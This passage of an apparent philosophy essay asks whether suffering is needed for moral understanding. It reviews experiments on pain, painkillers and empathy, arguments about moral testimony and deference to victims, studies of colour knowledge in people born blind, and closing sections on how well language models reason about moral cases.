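In *Experiencing Physical Pain Leads to More Sympathetic Moral Judgments*, Xiao, Zhu and Luo (2015) studied a moral judgement that is not specifically about pain, with a story psychologists have long used to study moral reasoning. A druggist charges ten times what a drug costs him to make. Heinz, whose wife is dying, can raise only half the price. The druggist refuses to lower it or let him pay later, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Chinese students rated how moral the theft was on a scale from 1 to 5.

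Before reading the story, half the students held a hand in icy water for as long as they could, and the others held a hand in warm water for 90 seconds. On a scale from 0 to 10, the first group rated their pain at about 6 on average and the second group at about 1. In both of Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the students who had been in pain were more tolerant of the theft. Pain accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in verdicts in the first experiment, which had 128 students, and about 19 per cent in the second, which had 120. The two groups' average verdicts differed by roughly 0.4 of a point in the first experiment and three quarters of a point in the second. It is odd that the same procedure had such different effects, and the true effect could be as small as in the first experiment or smaller.

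Xiao and colleagues think pain changed the verdicts by making the students more empathic. In the first experiment, the students who had been in pain scored 69 out of 105 on an empathy questionnaire, while the others scored 66. But the questionnaire covers general traits, such as wanting to help when you see someone struggling. A minute or two of cold water can hardly change such traits, though it may change how people describe themselves. In the second experiment, the researchers measured general empathy beforehand and found no difference between the groups. They then asked how the students felt about Heinz and his wife, and those who had been in pain reported more empathy.

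To test their explanation, they used mediation analysis, a statistical method, to estimate how much of pain's effect on the verdict passed through empathy. In the first experiment, the total empathy score seemed to account for some of the effect, but none of its parts did so alone. In the second, the total score accounted for none of it, and only one part accounted for any, the students' reports of how hard they had tried to see things from Heinz's point of view. Both of these indirect effects were only just distinguishable from zero, and according to the published figures for the second experiment, trying to see Heinz's point of view accounted for less than a tenth of pain's effect on the verdict.

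Even this small part is open to doubt, because the researchers randomly assigned which students felt pain but not which ones took Heinz's perspective. A student who had already concluded that Heinz did nothing wrong might well say afterwards that she had tried to imagine being him. The questions about perspective were also about Heinz, who was not in pain, rather than his wife. The students' concern and compassion for the couple had almost no correlation with their verdicts (0.06). Pain increased the students' empathy and changed their verdicts, but there is little evidence that it changed their verdicts by increasing their empathy.

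The researchers also varied the wife's illness, which was either a very painful cancer or a fatal illness that did not hurt. The students' own pain made them more tolerant of Heinz in both versions, with no reliable difference between the two. Xiao and colleagues infer that pain had made the students more responsive to people in need generally, not just to people in pain. This may be true, but in the story they print, Heinz tells the druggist that his wife is in great pain, and nothing indicates that they removed this sentence from the painless version.

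### Why the changed verdict need not be a better one

The experiment can't show whether pain improved or worsened the students' moral judgement, because there is no independent way to check which answer to the story of Heinz is right. People who think that a life obviously matters more than a druggist's profit will say that the cold water helped the students to see this. People who think that breaking into a shop is wrong even for good reasons will say that the students judged worse because they were sore. It would be circular to argue that pain improves moral judgement because people in pain tend to excuse Heinz, and that Heinz deserves to be excused because pain improves moral judgement.

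Many things besides pain change people's verdicts without being thought to give insight. A teacher may mark more generously after a good lunch, for example, but few people would think the lunch had helped the teacher see how good the essays were. According to the aid claim, pain is different because it is relevant to the question being judged. This is plausible when the question is how much cold hurts a prisoner, but less so in the Heinz story, where the question is whether need can justify theft.

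Pain does not always make people more generous. Xiao and colleagues discuss an experiment by Alessandra Mancini and colleagues (2011) with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts the division or leaves both with nothing. Proposers in pain from a laser made fewer fair offers, and responders in pain accepted more offers. Mancini and colleagues thought that pain had made both sides more self-centred, while Xiao and colleagues suggest that it affects people who feel powerful differently from people who feel powerless. On either explanation, if every change that pain makes were an improvement, we would have to conclude that the proposers were right to think they owed the other player less.

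Brock Bastian and colleagues (2014) found that strangers who had shared a painful experience, such as holding their hands in ice water, cooperated more in a later game. However, two later attempts to repeat the result, with more than 300 Czech and Slovak students in total, found no relevant effect.

### Taking pain away

If people judge other people's pain partly by their own, taking a painkiller should make others seem to be in less pain. Markus Rütgen and his colleagues in Vienna tested this with a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient (Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues, 2015, *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*). A doctor told volunteers that the pill was an expensive and very effective painkiller. The researchers then secretly gave them weaker electric shocks than before, so that the pill would seem to work. The control group got no pill.

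During the experiment, the volunteers sometimes received painful shocks and sometimes believed that a woman sitting near the scanner was receiving them. She was working for the researchers and felt nothing. The volunteers rated how painful their own shocks were, how painful hers were, and how unpleasant it was for them when she got one. Among the 102 people whose results the researchers analysed, the placebo lowered ratings of their own pain by 0.79 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. It lowered their ratings of the woman's pain by 0.52 and of their own unpleasant feelings about it by 0.44.

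A second experiment, with 50 people, added naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids. These chemicals relieve pain and seem to be partly responsible for the effects of placebos. All 50 took the supposed painkiller, and half also took naltrexone. Those who took naltrexone rated both their own pain and the woman's as highly as if they had never taken the placebo. Rütgen and colleagues conclude that empathy for pain is grounded in people's own experience of pain. But people who have never felt pain can still empathise with it, so the conclusion may apply only to how other people normally empathise.

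The Vienna experiment also bears on how accurately people judge others' pain. The researchers had made it clear that the woman had taken nothing, so the volunteers had no reason to think the pill had helped her. Those who took it still thought she was in less pain, apparently because they were in less pain themselves. Rütgen and colleagues call this an egocentric bias. It could also lead someone in unusually severe pain to overestimate others' suffering, which makes it harder to be sure that people with an arm in ice water judge torture more accurately than people who are comfortable.

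In two experiments with 194 American students, Dominik Mischkowski, Jennifer Crocker and Baldwin Way (2016) gave half of them a drink containing 1,000 milligrams of the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen), the amount in two ordinary tablets, and the other half a similar drink without the drug. An hour later, the students read about people who had, for example, trodden on a drawing pin or lost their father. Those who had taken paracetamol thought these people were in less pain and felt less distress for them. In the first experiment, their average distress about the physical injuries was 2.15 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.75 in the other group. In the second experiment, the drug also made blasts of noise less unpleasant for the students themselves. This seemed to explain some of their reduced empathy for another student who they imagined was hearing the same blasts.

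Paracetamol may dull feelings in general, not just pain. In *A Social Analgesic?*, Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2019) tested whether it also reduces empathy for other people's pleasure. Students who had taken it felt less pleasure when they read about someone else's happy experiences, and shared less of that person's pleasure, but they were just as good at recognising how pleased the person was (Ohio University, *OHIO study*, 2019). Placebos may have similarly broad effects. According to the University of Vienna's *New paper on empathy for pain* (2021), a supposed painkiller also changed people's responses to unpleasant touch, whether they or someone else felt it.

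Several later studies did not find that paracetamol reduced empathy for pain. Vojcek, Robbins and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Acetaminophen on Cognitive and Emotional Pain Empathy*, gave 127 people paracetamol or sugar and showed them pictures of hands and feet, some in painful situations. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. When the researchers analysed men and women separately, men who had taken paracetamol saw less pain in the pictures than men who had taken sugar, but women showed no difference. Dividing a sample after finding no overall effect makes a chance finding more likely, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

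The Vienna group has also failed to repeat its own finding. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) found no sign that a placebo for one part of the body reduces empathy for pain in that part. In *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person’s Pain*, Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022) used a pill again and announced their predictions in advance. The pill reduced the volunteers' own pain, but it had almost no effect on how much pain they thought the other person felt or how unpleasant they found that person's pain. The differences were between 0.04 and 0.15 standard deviations, much smaller than in 2015.

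Each of these 90 volunteers could also choose between leaving the other person to receive six shocks and squeezing a handle hard to spare them between one and five. Those who had taken the pill chose to help less often than the other group when their effort would spare only one shock, but equally often when it would spare several. Across both groups, volunteers who found it more unpleasant to watch the shocks helped slightly more often, but their estimates of how painful the shocks were had no connection with how often they helped. This suggests that the pill affected what people were willing to do about the pain more than what they knew about it, although the correlation with unpleasantness was weak.

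The most recent experiment separates feeling from judgement more clearly. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, gave 35 people naltrexone on one day and a dummy pill on another. The researchers told participants that both pills improved the quality of the brain scan, so they had no reason to expect a change in pain. On naltrexone, people found their own shocks less painful and found it less unpleasant to watch someone else being shocked, although the researchers had predicted that the drug would make pain worse. But their estimates of how much the other person was hurting did not fall by a reliable amount.

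People in the earlier experiments may have given lower estimates of others' pain because they believed in the painkiller rather than because they felt less pain themselves. But Braunstein and colleagues tested only 35 people, so they could easily have missed a small change. They also point out that the placebo studies all come from their own laboratory and that others have yet to repeat them. In a similar study from Beijing, *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020) selected people who responded well to placebos. They found that a placebo reduced activity in part of the insula when these participants looked at pictures of people in pain. This does not necessarily mean that the participants judged the pain less accurately.

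None of these experiments measured whether participants thought it was wrong to give the other person shocks. If painkillers do reduce empathy, someone who has taken one may still think the shocks are just as wrong but be less troubled by them. For example, a surgeon who takes paracetamol for a bad back probably still understands why patients need anaesthetics.

### People who have lived through hardship

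Experiments can only hurt people briefly and mildly, so researchers studying serious suffering have to find people who have already been through it. Daniel Lim and David DeSteno (2016) asked people about adversity in their lives, such as illness, violence and bereavement. Those who had faced more severe adversity tended to be more empathic, and so more compassionate. The more compassionate people did more to help others in need.

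Causes are harder to identify here than in a laboratory experiment, because people were not randomly assigned to suffer. Sensitive people may remember their misfortunes as more severe and also feel more for others. Participants also reported their own empathy, and people who have suffered a great deal may like to think it made them kinder. Their helping is better evidence, because they had to give something up to do it.

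Alexandra Hartman and Benjamin Morse (2020) studied a much more demanding kind of help. In 2010 and 2011, violence after a disputed election in Ivory Coast drove many people into eastern Liberia, where local families took them into their homes. Hartman and Morse found that Liberians who had experienced violence during their own country's civil wars hosted more refugees. They also more strongly preferred refugees in distress and were less biased against those of a different ethnic group or religion.

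This last finding comes closer than the others to showing better judgement. Hosts with only one spare room have to decide who needs it most, and a family's religion does not affect how much they need shelter. If people who had experienced violence gave more weight to need and less to religion, most of us would say they judged better, and we can say so without assuming that suffering gives insight. Another possible explanation is that some hosts were returning help, since many Liberians had found shelter in Ivory Coast during their own wars. Whatever caused the difference, people can learn that religion is irrelevant to need without living through a war.

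Lim and DeSteno (2020) later reported another apparent improvement. People often feel less compassion for many victims than for one, which is hard to defend, since eight starving children need more help than one. People who had been through a lot of adversity did not show this drop. Lim and DeSteno think this is because these people were more confident that they could make a difference. If so, adversity helped by teaching them about their own abilities, as Corns would expect, rather than by showing them how bad it is to starve.

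### When experience makes people harsher

Rachel Ruttan, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loran Nordgren (2015) found that hardship can also reduce compassion. In one of their studies, people taking part in an organised plunge into icy Lake Michigan read about a man who had meant to do the same but lost his nerve. Those who read the story a week after their plunge felt less compassion and more contempt for him than those who read it beforehand.

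The researchers found the same pattern with more serious hardships. One story was about a man who could not find work and eventually started selling drugs. People who had once been unemployed but had since found a job judged him more harshly than people who were unemployed at the time or had never lost a job. In another study, people who had been bullied felt less compassion than others for a bullied teenager who lashed out violently, but more compassion than others when the teenager coped well.

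Ruttan and her colleagues explain this by what people remember. People who have got through a hard time may forget how distressing it was, but they remember that they got through it. They therefore think it was easier to endure than it seemed at the time, and they blame others who fail to endure it. Most people don't expect this. When the researchers asked which of two teachers would be more compassionate to a bullied pupil, nearly nine out of ten people chose the one who had been bullied himself.

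The studies show that people who found work after being unemployed judge the man in the story more harshly than people who are still looking, but they don't show which group judges him correctly. A woman who found work after two years of rejections knows that it can be done without selling drugs, and she may be right that the man gave up too soon. But she may have had savings or a helpful family, and may have forgotten how hopeless she felt in the second winter.

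The disagreement is still a problem for the view that suffering gives access to moral truth. Currently and formerly unemployed people have both suffered from unemployment, yet they reach opposing verdicts. At least one group must be judging the man too kindly or too harshly, so having gone through something does not ensure that people correctly judge others who go through it. A defender of the aid claim could say that only present suffering helps, as the ice water experiment suggests. But then most of the people we consult for their experience, such as former prisoners and recovered addicts, would have lost the advantage we consult them for.

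These findings can be reconciled with those of Lim and DeSteno, who asked about compassion for people in need. Ruttan and her colleagues asked instead about people who had failed to cope with a hardship that the person judging them had overcome. A man who grew up poor could show both patterns, giving generously to a food bank but having no patience with a brother who is always in debt. The refugees in Liberia had not failed at anything, which may be why memories of war made their hosts more welcoming.

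Studies of people who are suffering at the time agree more with one another. Tired students judged sleep deprivation more harshly, students who had just been in icy water were more tolerant of Heinz, and people still going through a hardship were more forgiving of those who gave up. In each case, people in distress sided with someone who was suffering or in need. They may have understood that person better, but we would expect the same results if people simply tend to side with others in a similar position.

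### Comparing estimates with what people report

Researchers can test who judges suffering more accurately by asking people about it while they are suffering. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) did this with patients with kidney failure who needed dialysis, which takes several hours on several days a week. For a week, patients and healthy people carried small computers that prompted them at random times to rate their mood. The patients were in about as good a mood as the healthy people. But when healthy people imagined being on dialysis, they expected to be in a much worse mood than the patients were.

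People who have not had an experience sometimes underestimate how bad it is, as they seemed to do with the cold, but here they overestimated it, apparently because they did not realise how far people get used to things. The patients were also mistaken in thinking that they would have been much happier if they had never been ill, as the healthy people's ratings suggest that the difference would have been small.

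A health service deciding how much to spend on preventing kidney failure would therefore be misled if it relied on how healthy people imagine the disease, and might also be misled if it asked patients how much happier they would be without it. It would do better to use patients' reports of how they felt from hour to hour.

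## What can be learned from other people's words

Dialysis patients can tell a health service how they feel because they know it first-hand. Whether people can also learn moral truths by taking someone's word for them is more controversial. If they can, a woman who had never suffered could learn from others that suffering is bad, much as she learned her date of birth.

### Taking a moral view on trust

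One of Hills's examples is Eleanor, who likes meat but has begun to wonder whether eating it is wrong. She asks a friend whose judgement she knows to be good. The friend says it is wrong, and Eleanor believes her without thinking further. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, accepts that people can gain moral knowledge this way. But Eleanor doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong, because she lacks the six abilities that Hills thinks understanding requires. If someone asks her about fish, or about cows that live well, she will have to go back to her friend. Hills compares moral understanding to knowing how to swim, which people learn mostly by practice and not from explanations.

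Hills values understanding partly because it lets people act for the right reasons. Suppose a shopkeeper gives the correct change only because someone told him that this is right. He does the right thing, but he isn't responding to what makes it right, such as the fact that the money belongs to the customer. Hills still thinks it is fine for children to trust others about what is right, and for adults to do so when their own judgement is too biased or flawed.

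If Hills is right about knowledge, the knowledge claim is false, because people who have never suffered can learn from others that suffering is bad. Her view doesn't support the understanding claim either, because Eleanor lacks practice in moral reasoning and may have suffered more than her friend. Vanello (2025) says in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* that Hills thinks people can learn to explain why something is wrong without having been its victim or seen it happen. The physician who has never felt pain could get the practice she needs by discussing cases with her colleagues.

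*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that trusting others about morality is no worse than trusting them about anything else. In one example, a journalist is about to travel to a war zone and can't decide whether it would be a lie to dodge her family's questions. She asks a friend and does what the friend says. The friend may be less biased, or better at distinguishing lies from tact, as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. If the journalist insisted on thinking it through again herself, she might talk herself into the answer that suited her.

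Some cases of trusting other people about morality seem disturbing. A man sees a child drowning, worries about his expensive suit, and phones a friend to ask whether he should save her. Sliwa thinks we are disturbed because he has to ask. Since he does, he is right to trust the answer. She compares people like him to someone with severe colour-blindness, who doesn't need an expert to tell him what colour something is, because almost anyone sees colours better than he does. A Vulcan who wanted to know whether agony is bad would be in the same position.

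Trusting other people works less well when they disagree. If some experts say that a painting is by Monet and others say it is a fake, the owner can't settle the matter by believing whichever expert she meets. Sliwa says Eleanor is in the same position, because thoughtful people disagree about whether eating meat is wrong. Hardly anyone denies that agony is bad, so the Vulcan could learn this from almost anybody. It would have more trouble finding out whether a fish's pain matters as much as a person's, since people who have felt plenty of pain disagree about that.

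The Vulcan would also have to choose its advisers. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Sliwa argues that this takes some moral competence, such as the ability to recognise kindness and good sense. The Vulcan might learn to recognise these qualities from what people do. If it could not, it would have to rely on what most people say, and in some centuries most people would have told it that slavery was acceptable.

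Erich Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, argues that a much more radical view is a serious option. On this view, other people's word is the only basic source of justification for moral beliefs, so a person's own suffering could not be such a source. He admits that many will find this ridiculous. One obvious difficulty is explaining how the first person to believe that cruelty was wrong could have been justified.

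### Deferring to people who have suffered injustice

Karen Jones describes Peter, who is against sexism but bad at noticing it. The women in his housing cooperative sometimes say that a man who wants to move in is sexist, and Peter often can't see why. He feels he has to judge for himself, and eventually leaves because he wants no part in decisions that seem unjust to him. Jones thinks he should have believed the women. In *Reply to Wiland* (1999), Jones adds that we can learn about values in this way from people who hardly know us, but someone has to know us quite well to advise us on what to do.

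The women's advantage over Peter may come from practice, since they have met more sexist men and had more reason to pay attention. In *Moral Deference* (1992), Laurence Thomas makes the stronger claim that even well-meaning outsiders can't reconstruct, by reasoning or imagination, the emotional lives of people in a group that others look down on. A white man may know that shop assistants follow black customers around, but he has not grown up expecting it, and one unpleasant afternoon in a shop would not give him the feelings of someone who has. Thomas concludes that the white man owes deference to black people when they describe what this does to them. This deference is a presumption in favour of people of goodwill who speak from knowledge of their own experience, and it doesn't require him to believe everything he hears.

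Thomas's argument is about a particular kind of suffering. A white man with a painful disease may have suffered far more than a healthy black colleague, but that gives him no authority on racism. So even if Thomas is right, it does not follow that people who have suffered more understand morality better in general.

Standpoint theorists, many of them feminist philosophers, hold that people who are worse off in society can know some things about it better than those who are better off. Uma Narayan argued in 1988 that oppressed people's emotional responses to oppression are part of their knowledge of it, but she did not claim that they know more about its causes. A farm labourer may know exactly how a landlord humiliates his tenants but not why the law allows it, especially if the labourer never had the chance to go to school.

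Lidal Dror doubts that the feelings themselves add much. As Vanello explains, Dror imagines Jane, a white woman who knows every fact about the oppression of black Americans, including the moral facts. She doesn't know how it feels to be a black woman facing discrimination, but Dror thinks she can understand how racism works as well as anyone. Oppression is wrong mostly because of what it does to people, such as restricting their freedom, and Jane can learn about this from books. Dror grants that victims are better placed to know whether a particular experience hurts. On this view, oppressed people usually know more about oppression, but only because they have had more opportunity and reason to learn about it.

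Vanello agrees that Jane could explain why racism is wrong and recognise new examples of it, but thinks her understanding would still be incomplete. He discusses Carmita Wood, an administrator at Cornell University. An eminent scientist repeatedly groped her, and once cornered her in a lift and kissed her. She developed pains in her neck and back, and resigned when the university did not transfer her. According to Vanello, part of what makes sexual harassment wrong is that the victim afterwards has to come to terms with being someone this has happened to, which is painful. Only people who have been through it know what this pain is like, so only they understand this part of the wrong.

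This pain is plausibly part of the wrong. But readers of Vanello's paper who have never suffered harassment can now mention the pain when they explain why harassment is wrong, and can look for it in other cases, such as burglary or betrayal. They still don't know what it feels like. Wood's case does not settle the earlier question of whether this is a gap in their *moral* understanding.

Her case does show that victims may also depend on other people's words. When she applied for unemployment benefit, an official asked why she had left her job. She was too ashamed to describe what had happened, so she said her reasons were personal, and she did not get the benefit. The term "sexual harassment" did not yet exist. Women who took up her case found that many of them had similar stories, and came up with the term while planning a campaign. Briana Toole, another philosopher Vanello discusses, thinks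 that oppressed people gain this kind of knowledge by comparing their experiences in groups, and that others can learn it by taking part.

Pearlman and Williams argue in *Why You Ought to Defer* that we normally have a duty to believe members of marginalised groups about experiences we don't share, and to act accordingly. In *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, Chamberlain (2024) extends this to philosophers, who might think their job requires them to be critical of everyone. He thinks they should start from trust and keep talking to the people concerned. This is good advice even if Dror is right, because few philosophers know as much as Jane.

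### Sufferers can be mistaken, and they disagree

Suffering can also make people worse judges. A man who was once mugged may see a threat in every teenager with a hood up. Sliwa notes that a woman may see sexism in remarks that aren't sexist, and that someone with many siblings is not necessarily a good judge of fairness. In *You Just Won't Understand*, a Persuasion interview about whether oppressed people have special knowledge, Fraser says that academics who write about this are well aware of how disadvantage damages people's ability to know things. For example, someone who works two jobs has little time to read.

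People who have been deprived for a long time may not even recognise their own suffering. The economist Amartya Sen cites a survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. Sen thought the widows were no healthier, but had learned to expect so little that they did not see their condition as something to complain about. A doctor could have judged their health more accurately than they did, even without ever having gone hungry.

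People who have suffered the same thing may draw opposite conclusions from it. In the United States, some relatives of murder victims campaign for the killer's execution, while others belong to groups that oppose the death penalty. They would probably agree about how terrible it is to lose a child to murder, and the rest of us should believe them about that. But they disagree about what the killer deserves, so an outsider can't learn whether the death penalty is right just by taking their word for it.

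Even when sufferers agree, some can explain much more than others. Vanello reports Avishai Margalit's view that all Holocaust survivors can testify that they suffered, but only some can make the evil of it clear to people who were not there. Vanello regards this ability as an achievement that comes from facing painful memories and working out what they have in common with other people's. If that is right, suffering provides the material for this knowledge, but people still have to think a good deal to obtain it.

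### Whether severe suffering is beyond description

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people things that no description could. One of her examples is having a first child. Friends can tell a couple about the broken nights and the overwhelming love, but the couple can't know what having a child will be like for them until the baby arrives. Paul thinks such experiences may also change what people care about. A woman who doesn't want children may be delighted once she has one, so her present preferences are a poor guide to how she would value the experience.

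Severe suffering seems to fit this description. The writer Jean Améry, whom the Gestapo arrested in Belgium in 1943, wrote that it would be senseless to try to describe the pain he felt when his torturers hung him by his arms until his shoulders dislocated. He also thought torture had changed him for good. In *At the Mind's Limits* (1966), he says that a prisoner loses his trust in the world with the first blow, including his confidence that others will respect the boundaries of his body, and never fully regains it.

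Améry could not put the pain into words, but he explained what it is to lose this trust, and readers who have never been hit can understand him. They learn a reason torture is wrong that they might not have thought of. This reason helps them understand how torture differs from surgery without anaesthetic better than exact knowledge of the pain would.

People may also know parts of the experience separately. A woman who has had a kidney stone knows how bad pain can get, and if someone has held her down, she knows something about being helpless. A torture survivor could tell her to imagine both at once, without knowing when they would end. Her idea of torture would still be approximate, but much better than before. Like Lee, the philosopher Yuri Cath thinks this kind of knowledge comes in degrees, and he adds that people can gain some of it from others, though not as much as those who have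 had the experience.

People can learn that agony is bad even if no description can convey what it is like. Paul argues that a couple deciding whether to have a child can't tell whether they would be glad to have one. The same isn't true of torture, since nobody needs to be tortured to find out whether she would like it. Paul herself allows that we can know it would be bad to be eaten by a shark without experiencing it.

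People who are told about a pain they have never felt may not learn how bad it is. Sliwa offers an explanation of why the same words teach some people more than others. Suppose a doctor says that a friend died of small cell carcinoma. Another doctor can rule out other types of lung cancer, but someone who has never heard of these types learns only that it was not, say, a heart attack. Likewise, if a patient says that his leg burns more than it aches, a nurse who has had both feelings can rule out possibilities that would never occur to a Vulcan. Sliwa therefore thinks that experience improves moral understanding. On her account, understanding why something is wrong means knowing enough about why it is wrong, and victims usually know more.

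Sliwa also thinks that seeing something can teach people more than anyone could tell them. Her example is George Orwell's essay about a hanging in Burma. The prisoner stepped aside to avoid a puddle on the way to the gallows, and Orwell suddenly saw how wrong it is to end the life of a healthy man. But Orwell wasn't suffering himself, and he was struck by the man still thinking about puddles rather than by any pain. The example may even count against Sliwa, because most people moved by the scene have only read about it.

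### Colour knowledge without sight

Researchers can ask people born blind what they know about colour, as a stand-in for asking a Vulcan what it has learned about pain from conversation. In 1690 the philosopher John Locke described a blind man who had thought hard about colours and announced that he finally understood scarlet, which he said was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke took this to show that words cannot give anyone the idea of a colour, but experiments suggest that blind people know a good deal more about colour than this man did.

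In 2018 Armin Saysani and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to rate how similar pairs of colours were, using only the colours' names. A statistical method called multidimensional scaling can turn such ratings into a map on which similar colours are close together. The blind participants' map looked much like that of the sighted participants, and both resembled the colour wheel. People born blind can therefore learn that orange is closer to red than to blue. Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper had found something similar in 1992 with people who had red-green colour-blindness. They arranged colour names much as others do, although they could not see some of the differences when they judged the colours themselves.

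Judy Kim, Giulietta Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) tested what people know about the appearance of animals. They gave 20 adults who were born blind, and two groups of 20 and 35 sighted adults, tasks such as ordering animals by size and sorting them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed about everything except colour. But colour was also what sighted people found easiest to put into words, so if blind people learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known the most about colour. Kim and her colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what animals look like from other things they know. Someone who knows that an animal is a kind of bird can infer that it has feathers, but not what colour they are.

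Two years later, Kim, Bedny and other colleagues compared knowledge of colour facts with understanding of why things have the colours they do. Blind participants were less likely than sighted participants to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to be the same colour than two cars. Both groups also made similar inferences about invented objects and gave similar explanations, such as that a stop sign has to be easy to recognise, whereas buyers can choose a car's colour. So conversation had taught the blind participants the principles better than the individual facts. Hills describes the reverse in Eleanor, who learned a fact from her friend without learning the principles behind it. This may be because the blind participants had learned from a lifetime of conversations rather than just one.

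An earlier study found that people may know a fact and yet not use it. Andrew Connolly, Lila Gleitman and Sharon Thompson-Schill (2007) gave people three items at a time and asked which was the odd one out. When the items were fruits and vegetables, colour influenced the sighted participants' choices but not those of participants born blind. This was true even of the blind participants who knew the items' colours.

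Blind and sighted people also seem to store this knowledge in partly different areas of the brain. In 2020 Xiaoying Wang and colleagues scanned people as they thought about the colours of fruit and vegetables. In both groups, activity in part of the left anterior temporal lobe, towards the front of the side of the brain, reflected which items were similar in colour. Activity in other regions, including some involved in seeing colour, reflected this only in sighted people. This suggests that sighted people know colours in two ways and that blind people share one of them. It does not show what the second way lets sighted people do that blind people can't, apart from picturing the colours.

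### From colour to pain

These results make it likely that someone who had never felt pain could learn a lot about it from others. She could learn which pains resemble each other and which are worse, as blind people learn the colour wheel. She could also learn why an infected tooth throbs but a healthy one doesn't, as blind people learn why stop signs are all red. This fits how well people with congenital insensitivity to pain rated written descriptions of injuries.

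But blind people can know all this about colours without knowing how any of them look, and how pain *feels* may be what makes it bad. None of the experiments tested whether blind people know how red looks, and it is hard to see how they could. A positive result would have been strong evidence that words can convey what an experience is like. So the studies don't refute Hewitt's view that nobody can convey badness to someone who has never felt it.

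A closer parallel is the beauty of a sunset, which seems to depend on how the colours look. A blind woman can learn from other people that sunsets are beautiful, and more beautiful with some clouds, but many people would still say that she doesn't understand what is beautiful about them. If the badness of pain is like the beauty of a sunset, a Vulcan's understanding would have the same gap. But she could not use what she knows to judge an unusual sunset that nobody had described to her, whereas the Vulcan might judge an unusual case of suffering quite well once it knew how badly the victim wanted the suffering to stop.

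A different worry is that a Vulcan might know that an operation would be agonising but leave this out when deciding whether to recommend it, as the blind participants in the study with fruits and vegetables left out the colours they knew. But those participants had no reason to think that colour was important to the task, while a reasoner who had heard all its life that pain matters would have a reason to consider it.

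People born blind learn about colour from words, much as language models do, but they can compare it with what they perceive through other senses. The man who thought of a trumpet had at least grasped that scarlet is vivid. A Vulcan has never had an unpleasant experience of any kind, so it has nothing similar to compare pain with. People born blind are in this respect more like the physician, who can think of grief when a patient tells her about his pain.

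## What artificial systems show

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from an enormous amount of text by predicting how it continues. Their developers then train them to give answers that people find helpful. A good model can explain at length why it is wrong to burn someone, though it has never been burned itself. If it feels nothing, and if its explanations are as good as they seem, the claim that understanding morality requires feeling pain is hard to defend.

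### An imperfect test case

Language models learn from text that includes novels, court reports and messages posted by people with cluster headaches. Nearly everyone who wrote that text had suffered, so a model that judged cruelty well would not show that moral understanding is possible without anyone having suffered.

Nobody knows for certain that models feel nothing. Asking them doesn't help, because a model trained on human writing would describe pain fluently whether or not it felt any, and its developers can train it to claim or deny feelings. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. The median researcher thought there was a 1 per cent chance that any AI system already had subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive or feel things from its own point of view. The median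 rose to 25 per cent for 2034 and 70 per cent for 2100. The public's medians were 5, 30 and 60 per cent.

These are guesses about the systems of 2024, mostly by people who are experts in building them. A Vulcan, which feels neither pleasure nor pain, would also count as having subjective experience, so the chance that a system feels pleasure or pain can't be higher than the chance that it has subjective experience. Given these figures, it was reasonable in 2024 to treat a language model as a reasoner without feeling, but this will become less reasonable if the forecasts are right.

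Dreksler and colleagues also asked which tasks an AI would need subjective experience to do as well as a human. Most of the public thought it would need such experience to be a therapist or judge, but there was no task for which most researchers thought so. A judge has to understand why acts are wrong, so many of the public seem to believe something like the understanding claim. The researchers could accept that claim too, if they think a machine could give a judge's verdicts without understanding them.

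### How good the answers are

In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to rate ethical advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' letters in the *New York Times*. The participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. But they may have been responding to tone and thoroughness rather than to whether the advice was right, because people write to a columnist about questions they find hard, and most participants would have found them hard too.

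Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divided moral reasoning into five tasks. Six models and some members of the public read short stories about moral problems, then picked out the features that mattered, weighed them, explained why they mattered, reached a verdict, and named anything else they would need to know. Nearly 600 other people compared the answers in pairs. On twelve stories from earlier research, no model's answers were rated worse than the human ones on any task, and GPT-4o's were rated better on four. The published estimates imply that people would prefer GPT-4o's list of what mattered to the human one about 58 per cent of the time.

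The researchers suspected that these stories had made the task easier for the models by leaving out irrelevant details and using words like "steal". So they prepared twelve new stories that hid the important details among unimportant ones. This time three of the six models did worse than the human answers at picking out the important details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with an estimated 41 per cent chance of beating the human answer. GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as the humans, and so did a group of professional philosophers.

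These results concern noticing what matters in an unfamiliar case, the part of moral understanding that feelings seemed most likely to help with. But a lack of feeling does not explain them well, because GPT-4o presumably felt no more than Claude did. More likely causes are a difference in training or the researchers' use of GPT-4o to rewrite the stories. The researchers also chose the best of several human answers to each story, so an average person might have done no better than Claude.

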